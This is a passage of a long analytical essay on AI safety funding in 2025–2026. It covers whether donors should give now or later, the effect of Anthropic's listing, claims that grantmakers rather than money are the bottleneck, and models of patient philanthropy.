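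A second route works through matching. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can let a group accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. That extra dollar would have done some good elsewhere, so the match adds value only when the group does more good per dollar than what Good Ventures would otherwise have funded. Suppose that alternative does one unit of good per dollar. If the group does two units per dollar, the two new dollars do four units, Good Ventures gives up one elsewhere, and the outside donor has added three. If the group does only one unit per dollar, the outside donor has added just one, the same as without the match.

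The source of the money also matters in policy work. A group working on European policy benefits from having visibly European funders, so a dollar may do more if it comes from Stockholm than from California. A funder with its own judgement can also catch what the largest one misses. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, while AISTOF, the small fund for urgent gaps, was already paying for some of that research.

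Open Philanthropy's last reason was that the whole field is underfunded. It estimated that climate change philanthropy totaled $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. This may show that a gift does a lot of good, but it doesn't show that an outsider's gift does more good than one from Good Ventures, since both would go to the same field. The comparison is also already out of date, as the climate figure is only five to eight times Manifund's estimate of AI safety funding for 2026.

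The 2–5 range deserves some scepticism. Open Philanthropy was recruiting donors when it published the range, and it did not disclose the grants or calculations behind it. The direction is easier to believe than the size. When Good Ventures narrowed its giving, Open Philanthropy said in *An update from Good Ventures* that it expected marginal opportunities for other funders to look stronger as a result. The range must also depend on how much a donor gives. Someone with $1 million can choose among the best unfunded groups, but someone with $200 million would also have to fund many less promising ones.

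### The larger budgets of 2026

Then budgets grew so fast that Todd's description of 2024 no longer fit the field as a whole. Manifund expects $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round came to more than twice the top of its $14–28 million estimate. The fund had also estimated that its freedom track would give $2–4 million, but the track's recommendations came to $31 million.

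This doesn't refute Todd, whose case for giving early rested partly on his prediction that donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years. But anyone who makes the same case in November 2026 needs new evidence, and the general claim that AI safety is short of money has become hard to defend. Coefficient Giving now names staff time as its main constraint.

Narrower funding gaps remain. Good Ventures later became willing to consider more right-of-center AI policy work, but only case by case. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so it can focus on its most important bets. It also can't help a group by offering more money if the group has already accepted as much from Coefficient Giving as it is willing to take.

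The 2–5 ratio could even have risen. As Good Ventures gives more, it funds weaker projects, so its last dollar does less good. A policy group outside its scope then looks better by comparison, although the group's work has not improved. A donor who wants to know how much good a gift will do needs to assess the group itself, because a high ratio may only mean that Good Ventures' last dollar did little good.

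### Kaufman's $200,000

By the end of 2025, the argument for giving now no longer depended on a shortage of money across the field, only on money being scarcer than it would be later. Anthropic was reportedly considering a stock-market listing, and many of its early employees had ties to effective altruism.

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) explains the reasoning with an example. Kaufman, who is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics, usually gives away half his income and was considering giving more from his savings. He supposes that he has $200,000 to give, and that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then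 $10.1 million. The second $100,000 therefore raises the charity's income by 9% if he gives it this year, but by only 1% if he gives it next year.

If equal percentage increases do equal good, the $100,000 does about nine times as much this year. How strong the argument is depends almost entirely on the guess about other people's giving:

| What others give next year (they give $1 million this year) | Increase from $100,000 this year | Increase from $100,000 next year | Advantage of giving now |
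|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 9% | 1% | 9 times |
| $3.3 million | 9% | 3% | 3 times |
| $2 million | 9% | 5% | 1.8 times |
| $1 million | 9% | 10% | None; splitting is slightly better |

Kaufman had another reason to give early, which the percentages don't include. In his experience, programmes take time to scale up. A charity that has already grown a little has managers and plans in place when larger donations arrive, so he thought the best early gifts were those that prepared a group to use more money. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

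He also warned that Anthropic could fail, that the listing could take years, or that its employees could want to fund other things. Replies to *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* were more doubtful. One commenter put the chance of a listing by the end of 2028 at 30%, and the chance it would never happen at 50%. Another expected "moderate-heavy disappointment", because few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall and most find reasons to keep the money. Several commenters had the collapse of FTX in mind.

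Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 settled the first of these doubts, well before June 2027, the median date in the forecasting market Kaufman had quoted. The doubt about generosity remains. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders have promised 80% of their wealth, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that they can withdraw the promise. It also cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former staff who have pledged at least 10% of their income. That shows some commitment, but a tenth of a salary is a much smaller pledge than most of a fortune in shares.

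Kaufman's advice turned out well anyway. AI safety funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, before most of the staff could sell. For a charity whose income grew at the same rate, as in the second row of the table, $100,000 given in December 2025 was worth about three times as much as the same gift a year later. Nearly half of the increase in funding came from Coefficient Giving, an existing donor.

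A donor facing the same choice in late 2026 has a weaker case for giving now, because this year's total is already so large. Donors would have to give more than $18 billion to AI safety in 2027 to restore the ninefold advantage in the first row.

### Selling AI-company shares to give sooner

People who own shares in AI companies and plan to donate them have more to lose by giving early, since the shares may multiply while they wait. But well before Anthropic's listing, some people in the field were urging them to sell and give most of the money immediately. They accepted that the shares might beat the market, but their main argument was that other AI safety donors own the same shares. If one employee's $1 million in shares grows to $3 million, she ends up giving to a field in which her fellow donors also have three times as much to give.

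Technology companies and investors who oppose AI regulation hold AI shares too, so a rise in those shares would raise the price of political influence along with her budget. AI shares will probably do best if the technology advances fastest, in which case she would have the least time to use the profits. If she only wants to keep betting on AI, she can sell her private shares and buy shares in a listed company such as Nvidia, which she can sell on any trading day when a good project needs money.

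Events since December 2025 offer a rough test. Kaufman used a valuation of about $300 billion for Anthropic. After the shares fell in the first week of trading, Dagens PS put the company's value at a little over $1 trillion. An early shareholder's stake has probably grown somewhat less than the company's value, because new shares dilute old ones. The stake is therefore worth perhaps three times as much as it was, and the field's annual giving has also roughly tripled. By the percentage rule in Kaufman's example, an employee who sold and gave in December 2025 and one who waited have done about equally well.

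Waiting did better than the advocates of selling expected, but the result is provisional. The employee who waited still can't sell most of her shares, and by the time she can, their price and the field's budget will have changed again. The test also leaves out whatever the early gift made possible during the year, which was a large part of the case for selling. Successful organisations grow, and a grant that lets a group hire its first managers a year sooner may benefit it in every later year.

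### Influence over the later money

Early donors may also influence what the later money pays for. A new foundation with billions of dollars will at first have few staff and little experience of creating organisations, so it will mostly expand existing ones, which could include groups whose first year was funded by early donors.

People who make this argument call for "unhobbled" donors, who are free of the constraints on large funders. Such donors can decide in days, back projects that may embarrass them, and put their names to public campaigns. They can also do without a tax deduction, so they can more easily give to 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Under American law, these groups may lobby without limit, but gifts to them are not deductible. Most AI safety money comes as deductible gifts to 501(c)(3) nonprofits, which may do only limited lobbying.

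Donors who hold no AI shares may also have an advantage. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a December 2025 post, worried that groups would avoid work, such as campaigns to pause AI development, that might annoy donors whose fortunes depend on AI shares. Donors without such shares could fund work that Anthropic's employees are unlikely to support, and that work may still be short of money when everything else has plenty.

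The best example of early influence comes from Manifund's own appeal for donations, *Regranting in 2026*. It says that four people gave $143,000 through Manifund in 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus. The group grew and later merged with Resolution, the alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million. Manifund says that if its grant had bought shares in Timaeus, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total.

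The example shows that a small early grant can lead to something very large, but not how often that happens, because Manifund chose it afterwards as possibly the best AI safety grant of its year. The calculation also measures success by the money a group later attracts, and Resolution has yet to show what it can do with $160 million. Some of that money presumably reflects Coefficient Giving's confidence in Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, more than anything Manifund did in 2023.

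Coefficient Giving now reasons similarly about its own, far larger budget. In September 2026 it said that organisations need time to hire and plan, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". It hopes that building a larger field now will leave groups ready to spend future donations well. It also saw reason to hurry because AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years.

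Kaufman's arithmetic is harder for Coefficient Giving to apply. Kaufman could treat the field's income as fixed because his $200,000 barely changed it. When Coefficient Giving brings forward $500 million, it makes this year's money much less scarce, which reduces the advantage of giving early for every donor, including itself.

### Three funding windows

A funding window is a limited period in which a gift achieves more than usual. The case for giving now mixes three of them: the time before the new money arrives, the time before a political decision, and the time before transformative AI. These windows close for different reasons, and a donor can believe in one without the others.

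The new-money window closes gradually as other people begin to give. A donor who misses it loses some influence, but the work usually still gets done, since someone richer will probably pay for it. Gifts that help groups grow make the most sense during this window, because next year's donors can easily fund next year's research, but the managers it needs have to be trained beforehand. The value of giving early depends on how much Anthropic's employees give after the spring. If they give little, money in 2027 may be nearly as scarce as it is now, and donors will have had less reason to hurry.

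Political giving has fixed deadlines. Donors could influence the 2026 congressional elections only until 3 November. In March of that year, Kaufman gave $7,000 to Manny Rutinel's campaign in Colorado, the most one person may give a federal candidate across a primary and a general election in this cycle. New AI fortunes make other gifts less valuable, but they don't have the same effect on these because a billionaire can give a candidate no more than Kaufman did. The total therefore depends on how many people give.

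Donors cannot predict every chance to shape AI policy. An accident involving AI could push a government into writing new rules within weeks, and the groups with drafts and official contacts already in place would have the most influence. Those groups need funding in the years before the accident, so a donor who waited for it would miss most of the opportunity, even by giving before the vote.

Nobody knows how much time is left before transformative AI, and Kaufman came to give that limited time more weight than the new money. In Kaufman (2026), *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he wrote that he and his wife, Julia, had given half their income since 2014 and drew on savings to give 81% in 2025. He reasoned that their savings would be mostly useless if AI goes very badly, and unnecessary if it goes very well, because everyone would be rich. The money would improve their own lives only if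 the world stays fairly normal, which he thought increasingly unlikely.

This is a good argument for someone choosing between saving more for retirement and giving more, provided she can afford to be wrong. Kaufman could, since he would have about $1 million left if he paid off his house. The argument is much less useful for deciding when to give money already set aside for charity. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, a gift in 2029 still comes in time, unless the project needs more than two years to produce anything. A new research institute may need that long, while a grant for computing could be useful within weeks. The deadline for giving therefore depends on how long a project takes, and only the slow ones have to start now.

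The early arrival of transformative AI can also weaken the new-money argument. If it arrived in early 2028, Anthropic's employees would have had less than a year to give after their shares became free to sell, and much of their money would never have reached anyone. Money would have stayed scarce until almost then, so a dollar given in late 2027 could have done nearly as much as a dollar given today for any project quick enough to use it.

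Kaufman roughly estimated a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, mostly because of AI, though he asked readers not to rely on his numbers. Only about 10 of those 55 percentage points were for futures that go very badly. That leaves a 45% chance that the world looks much like it does today. He expects to have given away all his savings outside his retirement accounts by 2028.

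## The view that the field lacks grantmakers and founders, not money

A donor who decides to give now still needs someone to find a good project. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argued in May 2026 that far too few people could do this. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through gifts and investments, but that most of the money was held up because only a tiny number of advisers could vet projects or find people to start new ones.

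Muehlhauser, who was recruiting at the time, estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The job wouldn't go to a slightly weaker candidate instead, because Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it had planned. It had just extended the deadline for this hiring round because too few people had applied.

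A new grantmaker adds less value than the sum she moves suggests, because Muehlhauser himself says most of the money would have gone out later without her. Suppose she grants $30 million one year earlier than it would otherwise have gone out, and the delay would have reduced its value by a tenth. She adds the equivalent of $3 million, which is still many times her salary. She adds more if the delay would have stopped a project from ever starting, and less if a colleague would have found time to make the best of her grants anyway.

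### Why starting organisations takes so much staff time

Julian Hazell worked on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team for two and a half years before moving to Astralis in 2026. He guessed that there were 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide, or 70 to 90 people including programme leaders and advisers. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Dividing Manifund's total of $1.85 billion for 2026 by 30 to 60 grantmakers gives $31–62 million each, which is in line with Muehlhauser's figure.

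Hazell said that he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them properly. Without those assessments, he couldn't know how many deserved the money, but his account is the most direct evidence that the field lost good projects because of a staff shortage.

Answering applications is the quicker part of a grantmaker's job, because the applicant has already chosen a problem, found a team and written a budget. The grantmaker can still improve the project, for instance by asking the applicant to budget more for the most promising part or by making the second half of the grant depend on early results.

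In active grantmaking, the grantmaker also has to do the applicant's part. She first works out what the field is missing, which can take weeks of reading and talking to researchers. Then she sketches an organisation that could fill the gap, looks for someone able to run it, and tries to persuade that person to leave a good job. If he agrees, she helps him with the plan, budget and first hires. If he refuses, she starts again with someone else, and the search may end without a grant.

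Suppose a grantmaker works 40 weeks a year. If she takes two weeks to assess each application for $2 million, she can direct $40 million a year. If she instead takes 20 weeks to create each organisation that needs $2 million, she can direct only $4 million. She may still do more good by creating organisations, because another funder might have funded the applicants, while the new organisations would not have existed without her.

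Coefficient Giving chose to do more active grantmaking as its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner. Many of the gaps they worried about had attracted no good applications. Muehlhauser's examples included a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals to free up staff. Active grantmaking is slower, so the staff shortage is partly a result of the decision to do more of it.

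Open calls can still find plenty to fund. Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that its call for groups that help people into high-impact careers drew so many good applications that it gave about $13 million to 28 organisations, far more than planned. The call covered several causes, and most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements, which many groups already know how to run. Open calls probably work best for finding more projects of kinds that already exist. A call for AI company scorecards would have had few experienced applicants.

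### Scott Alexander's five organisations

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted Muehlhauser's account. He first complained about hiring. Hazell had once told him that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Alexander said that if so, employers should state this in job advertisements, because otherwise thousands of able people would waste effort on applications that had no chance. He had stopped urging his friends to apply.

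Muehlhauser replied that some jobs did need years of experience but that generalists could often start straight after university. He named four people on his team who had done so, including Hazell, and said they all directed large sums within 18 months. However, Coefficient Giving can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, so their careers are little evidence of other graduates' chances.

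Alexander's second complaint, which was harder to answer, questioned why a lack of staff should leave money unspent when existing organisations could use it. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's standards: Palisade, which demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour; Apollo Research; METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The total of $50 million is more than the minimum Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move in a year.

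He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose part-time recommenders spend a month or two looking at applicants and then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it works so badly that it does harm.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving thought well of could still have a funding gap, and only two of those reasons are about staff.

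| Reason for the gap | What is scarce | Would another grantmaker help? |
|---|---|---|
| The group wants money from other donors too | Other donors' money | Only by advising those donors |
| The extra work would do some good but falls below the funding bar | Projects good enough to fund | Only if she can improve the plan |
| The group became able to use more money soon after its last grant | Staff time to look at it again | Yes, but a larger first grant would also help |
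| The group is waiting for a renewal or expansion | Staff time | Yes |

The first reason supports part of Alexander's point, because it means some good groups are short of money. If METR, for example, wants no more than half its income to come from Coefficient Giving, hiring ten more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving won't close METR's funding gap unless they bring in other donors.

The second reason shows that Alexander and Muehlhauser were using different tests. Alexander asked whether another $10 million would do good on balance, as it would at most well-run organisations. Coefficient Giving asks whether it would do more good than other uses of the money. But this reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that the money would otherwise go unspent, because refusing a useful project that falls below the bar makes sense only if the funder expects to find something better later.

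The other two reasons do support Muehlhauser's view, and they also suggest an easier fix than hiring. A group with a good record doesn't need a full investigation every few months, so Coefficient Giving could give it more money at the start, or agree in advance to increase the grant when the group reaches a certain size.

Muehlhauser didn't say how often each reason applied. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the past year. That makes the first three reasons more likely for these groups than a long wait in the queue, but it's unclear which of the three applied.

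Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving was happy to generously fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, but that he had private information that made him doubtful about some of the others. He said most of the extra staff time from his hiring round would go to strategy and active grantmaking, which take much more time and background knowledge than choosing among applicants, as the fund does.

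This avoids Alexander's dilemma, because the fund can do good work that doesn't replace Coefficient Giving's. But it doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire part-time recommenders to clear its queue while its own staff looked for founders. Moskovitz in effect did something similar with his own money when he joined the fund's 2026 round, where outside recommenders decided how to spend it.

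### How much money each person moves

The table compares funders using Manifund's figures for staff working on AI safety. The ratios are rough because they rely on the 2026 forecasts and targets from the earlier list of funders.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Per staff member | Outsiders who help choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISTOF | $40M | 1 | $40M | None listed |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2 | $23M | 15 part-time evaluators |
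| Coefficient Giving | $1,000M | 75 | $13M | None listed |
| Longview | $200M | 18 | $11M | None listed |
| Astralis | $100M | 12 | $8M | None listed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 10 | $6M | 12 part-time recommenders |
| Manifund | $8M | 2 | $4M | Regrantors and public donors |

Manifund's count of 75 people for Coefficient Giving includes a share of support staff. The 43 people on its AI teams account for about $23 million each. The amounts per person differ tenfold, so there is no obvious limit to how much money one person can move. AISTOF's one employee may move as much as Muehlhauser expects a good recruit to move, and would move $25 million even on the lower estimate of the fund's giving.

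Coefficient Giving's growth also counts against a strict version of the staff-shortage view. It nearly tripled its AI safety commitments in 2026 while saying that staff time was its main constraint. Much of the increase came from larger grants. The average grant from the two funds in its public database rose from about $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in 2026, excluding the largest 2026 grant. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

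Staff time seems to limit the number of grant decisions a funder can make more than the amount it can give. When a funder has more money than staff time, small and medium-sized groups lose out, because a grantmaker can give away more money by spending a week on one large group than on several smaller ones.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows that part-time recommenders can find groups to fund when donors are willing to pay, though hurrying them has drawbacks. They recommended 115 grants, totaling more than twice the fund's upper estimate. In 2025, two of the fund's three tracks also exceeded their estimates. The freedom track recommended $13.99 million, when the fund had expected $2–4 million.

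The fund had more trouble checking what it had recommended. In September, the head of the company that runs its rounds said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some recommended applications had not gone ahead. The fund asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and risks were disputed. Three days after publishing the results, it withdrew one recommendation because of the researcher's public statements. These problems suggest the round could have used more staff time, although some were disagreements about values that more investigation might not have settled.

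### What is scarce at $10,000, $1 million and $50 million

Fully investigating a $10,000 grant can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. If an investigation takes 40 hours and a grantmaker's time costs $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, more than BlueDot's average rapid grant. BlueDot avoids most of that expense by keeping its application short and accepting that some grants will fail. It made 104 rapid grants in the 17 days to 1 November, about six a day. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* later showed a total of $4.3 million in 1,359 rapid grants. Neither money nor staff seems to be limiting BlueDot's grantmaking at this grant size, though it hasn't shown how many of its grants led to useful work.

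Other small funders have run out of money before they ran out of projects. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed under Manifund, gave away its whole $1 million budget to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers endorsed 91 applications, nearly three times as many as it funded. That is stronger evidence of a shortage of money than the acceptance rate of under 6%, which could just mean that most applications were weak. If the 33 winners were among those 91, another 58 projects had a reviewer's support but no grant. Funding those 58 at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost about $1.8 million more.

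This is some of the best evidence against Muehlhauser's view at the small end of the funding scale, though a project endorsed by one reviewer might not clear Coefficient Giving's bar. The field could easily find $1.8 million, but other funders held the money. A richer funder could fill the gap by trusting the reviewers' judgements instead of evaluating the projects again itself.

Alexander has faced both shortages in his own grants programme, which covers many causes besides AI and funded 42 of 654 applicants in 2025. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he turned down some good ideas because he couldn't examine them in enough depth and others because he didn't have enough money.

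Grantmakers' time is the main limit on $1 million grants, at least for groups that Coefficient Giving is willing to fund. A grant that size is too large to approve on a short form, but it takes about as much work as one ten times larger. To give out $30 million a year in $1 million grants, a grantmaker would have to complete 30 investigations. Coefficient Giving's two funds made 232 grants in 2025, or about five for each of the 43 people now on its AI teams. Some of those people don't investigate grants, but 30 a year still looks like a lot.

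When funders neglect small groups, they can't easily see what the field is losing. Coefficient Giving's first grant to MATS, in 2019, was for $250,000, when MATS was a side project with no permanent full-time staff. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. A grantmaker who looked only for large grants would have passed it over. MATS is a famous success, so we can't infer from it how many of today's small groups would do as well.

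For grants of $50 million, the scarce resource is people who can lead an organisation of that size. Coefficient Giving can investigate a few very large grants a year without many more staff, but it needs teams to fund. A researcher good enough to found an institute probably already has a senior job, often at an AI company that pays far more than a nonprofit.

Some people in effective altruism disagree and think the money has to come first, because founders can't plan a large organisation until they know someone will pay for it. They have a point, especially after FTX's collapse left people who had changed careers without their grants. If secure funding attracts new founders, some of the apparent shortage comes from earlier doubts about money. Several years of large, dependable grants would show how much of the shortage those doubts caused.

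### Faster approval and bigger grants

Coefficient Giving spent part of 2026 trying to use its grantmakers' time more efficiently. Besides simplifying approval, staff have shortened their investigations and dropped steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. Larger and longer grants, such as Epoch AI's, also save time because staff consider renewals less often.

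Delegating small grants to another organisation saves more time. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* told applicants to expect an answer within about six weeks. BlueDot, which now runs the programme, decides on career grants in 12 days on average. Six weeks was a target rather than an average, so the comparison isn't exact, but applicants probably get answers sooner now.

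Quicker decisions mean less checking, so a grantmaker who takes two weeks instead of two months is more likely to miss that a project would waste the money or accidentally speed up dangerous AI development. Large grants can turn out badly. One commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal, for example, called Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI terrible in hindsight. Nobody has published a comparison of how Coefficient Giving's fast and slow grants turned out, and it is too early to compare those approved this year.

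### Resolution

The $160 million for Resolution is the largest test of whether money can build a big research organisation quickly. Resolution aims to find reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in untested situations. It plans to use mathematics and experiments, with AI systems doing much of the work. Its first staff come from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 people within two years.

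According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving guaranteed $108 million and made the other $52 million depend on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers, so it will become a minor grantmaker.

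Part of the grant is thus held up by a lack of people, as Muehlhauser's view would predict. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one constraint on funding, and that its own recruiting of such researchers may make the shortage worse. It has no current plans to hire early-career researchers who need much mentoring. The grant therefore mostly moves experienced researchers between groups in the field at first. They may achieve more together than they did apart, but other groups lose them.

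Spending on computing could make the shortage of researchers matter less. The full grant comes to $2–4 million for each of the 40 to 80 people Resolution hopes to employ, and Resolution expects to spend heavily on running AI systems. If those systems can do useful alignment research, a small team could spend far more money well. Resolution is not confident that this will work in time. AI systems make mistakes, some of which are very hard to catch in research that depends on judgement.

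### Project Tailwind

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's September call for new organisations, is an attempt to find more founders. *About Project Tailwind* states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Besides taking proposals from the public, staff are contacting possible founders directly, paying for successful referrals and using talent scouts. They particularly hope to attract people working at leading AI companies.

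Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of funding:

- $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team;
- $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months, to launch and expand an organisation;
- $20 million to over $200 million for an outstanding founding team or an organisation with a strong record.

Founders who make good progress can apply for the next stage after as little as three months. They can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, which removes one reason to stay at an AI company. Coefficient Giving also tells applicants to consider joining an existing organisation instead of founding one, because a good researcher may achieve less by spending a year on payroll and office leases than by working in someone else's team.

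The call creates more work for the same grantmakers. Applicants send a proposal, and promising ones get a short pitch meeting. The strongest can skip the proposal. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer everyone, and it automatically rejects submissions that seem AI-generated or have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI. It may also stop taking submissions if too many arrive. A good founder with an unusual idea could easily get no reply.

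Hiring more grantmakers would help, but by the autumn a graduate who took Muehlhauser's advice would have found few jobs to apply for. Coefficient Giving had just finished a hiring round for its AI programmes and listed no open roles on 15 October. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis listed none on 1 November, although all four funders accepted general expressions of interest. The OpenAI Foundation was advertising 15 jobs, including one for a grantmaker on model safety. Funders may have filled their posts, or they may mainly need experienced people whom they would rather approach directly.

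In an update after 30 October, Coefficient Giving said Project Tailwind was still open. It did not say how many applications it had received, and it named no founders or grants. Even a team that received money in October might not run out of its first grant until mid-2027 or later.

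## The view that donors should keep some money back

When good founders are scarcer than money, a donor who gives everything this year may fund weak projects. She could instead invest part of the money and give it later, when there may be more good teams and she may know more about what works. People in this debate disagree about how much to hold back, for how long and in which investments, but almost nobody advises AI safety donors to give nothing in the meantime.

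### Patient philanthropy

The general case for waiting starts from the fact that most people would rather have something good today than in ten years, merely because it comes sooner. Economists call the strength of this preference the rate of pure time preference. Many philanthropists think the preference has no place in charity, because a person who needs help in 2050 matters as much as one who needs it now.

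*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* uses simple numbers to explain why a philanthropist who doesn't discount future welfare might invest instead of giving now. Suppose investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. These investors are indifferent between spending and saving when the cost of a unit of welfare rises by about 5% a year. The philanthropist earns the same 7%, so each year of waiting lets her buy about 2% more welfare.

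Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, worked out what a patient funder should do when a less patient one supports the same cause. His model has two funders who differ only in patience. They have fixed budgets, earn the same constant return and can see each other's spending. Extra spending at any given time does less and less good, and the model has no end date.

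In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder spends all her money first, and the patient funder starts spending his only when hers runs out. By his standards, she already spends too much on the early years, so his money does more good later. This happens even if she is only slightly more impatient than he is. She also gains from moving first, because she knows he will pay for the later years and can spend faster than she otherwise would.

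The patient funder's wait can last decades. Suppose he and the impatient funder have equal budgets, he discounts the future by 1% a year and the other by 5%, and equal percentage increases in spending do equal good, as in Kaufman's example. Under Trammell's formulas, he then waits about 24 years, or about 61 if he has only a tenth of the combined money. Forcing a small patient funder to spend sooner can be nearly as bad for him as confiscating his whole budget. This matters because American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year.

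In the model, the funders can also agree on a schedule that both prefer, and each keeps to it because the other could go back to the original split if it cheats. A patient donor who can talk to the other funders may therefore do better by negotiating a schedule with them than by simply waiting.

These assumptions fit AI safety poorly. Budgets have not stayed fixed, and returns have varied a lot. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) lets costs and returns vary over time, but the assumption of an endless horizon is a bigger problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that donations stop mattering, because of a catastrophe or because AI has transformed the economy. Both funders should then discount by roughly another 20 percentage points, which shortens the 24-year wait to under three years. According to *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*,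 the case for patience depends mainly on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. If it were unlikely to arrive this century, effective altruists should almost certainly be spending less now.

Most AI safety donors who hurry do so because they expect powerful AI soon, which isn't impatience in Trammell's sense. But his reasoning should still apply when funders disagree about timelines. If Coefficient Giving is spending heavily because transformative AI may be a few years away, a donor who thinks it is 15 years away has a good reason to save for the years in between. The case for saving is much weaker for a donor who shares Coefficient Giving's timelines.

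### What a donor could learn in a year

A donor may also wait because she expects to know more next year and can't take back a gift to the wrong project. Even money that hasn't reached a project yet can be restricted. A donor-advised fund, for example, is an account that holds money the donor has already given to charity, and she gets the tax deduction immediately. She can recommend grants from it at any time, but the money can't go to a political candidate and generally can't pay for unlimited lobbying by a 501(c)(4). One AI safety donor put a sizeable share of their wealth into such an account and a year later thought the best opportunities were ones it couldn't fund.

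The same donor uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much this flexibility might be worth. Suppose $1 for a favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 for that project in a year. If the donor will be free to pick something better next year, $1.40 might be enough to do the same good. An investment would then have to return more than 40%, instead of 70%, to justify waiting. That is still far more than most investments earn in a year.

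The usual reply is that people learn by spending. Nobody will find out whether AI systems can do most of the work in an alignment research group until someone pays for a group to try. A small donor can keep her money and learn from other people's grants, but if the largest funder also waited, there would be fewer results for anyone to learn from. Giving in stages has some of the benefits of both spending and waiting. Coefficient Giving, for example, made $52 million of its grant to Resolution depend on Resolution's progress.

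Donors can also learn something too late to use it. *we need unhobbled donors* points out that new recruits need time before they can do useful work, and that institutions ideally have years to earn policymakers' trust. If a donor discovers in 2028 that a policy group would have been the best choice in 2026, she can still pay for its staff, but the group will have missed two years of building working relationships.

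A donor who keeps the money in her own name also risks changing her mind about giving it away. The best protection is to give up control, for instance by handing the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution, but this removes much of the flexibility that made waiting attractive. Donor-advised funds are a compromise because the donor can't take the money back but can postpone grants indefinitely. They seem to pay out fairly quickly. *The third wave of American philanthropy* gives average payouts of 20–25% a year for donor-advised funds and 5–9% for foundations.

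### Saving until AI can do the work

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought make the boldest case for waiting in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research. They argue that markets don't seem to have priced in transformative AI, so a donor who expects it should also expect extraordinary investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times her money. They would hold most of the money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly make AI better.

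MacAskill and Davidson's main reason for keeping some money back is that it could buy far more once AI systems can fully replace human staff, because hiring would no longer be a bottleneck. If a security review that costs $3 million in salaries today cost $30,000 with AI labour, a donor whose $3 million had grown tenfold could pay for 1,000 reviews instead of one. MacAskill and Davidson suggest directing such labour at biodefence, information security, understanding how AI models work, and neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics. They expect large institutions to adapt slowly, leaving bargains for quicker donors.

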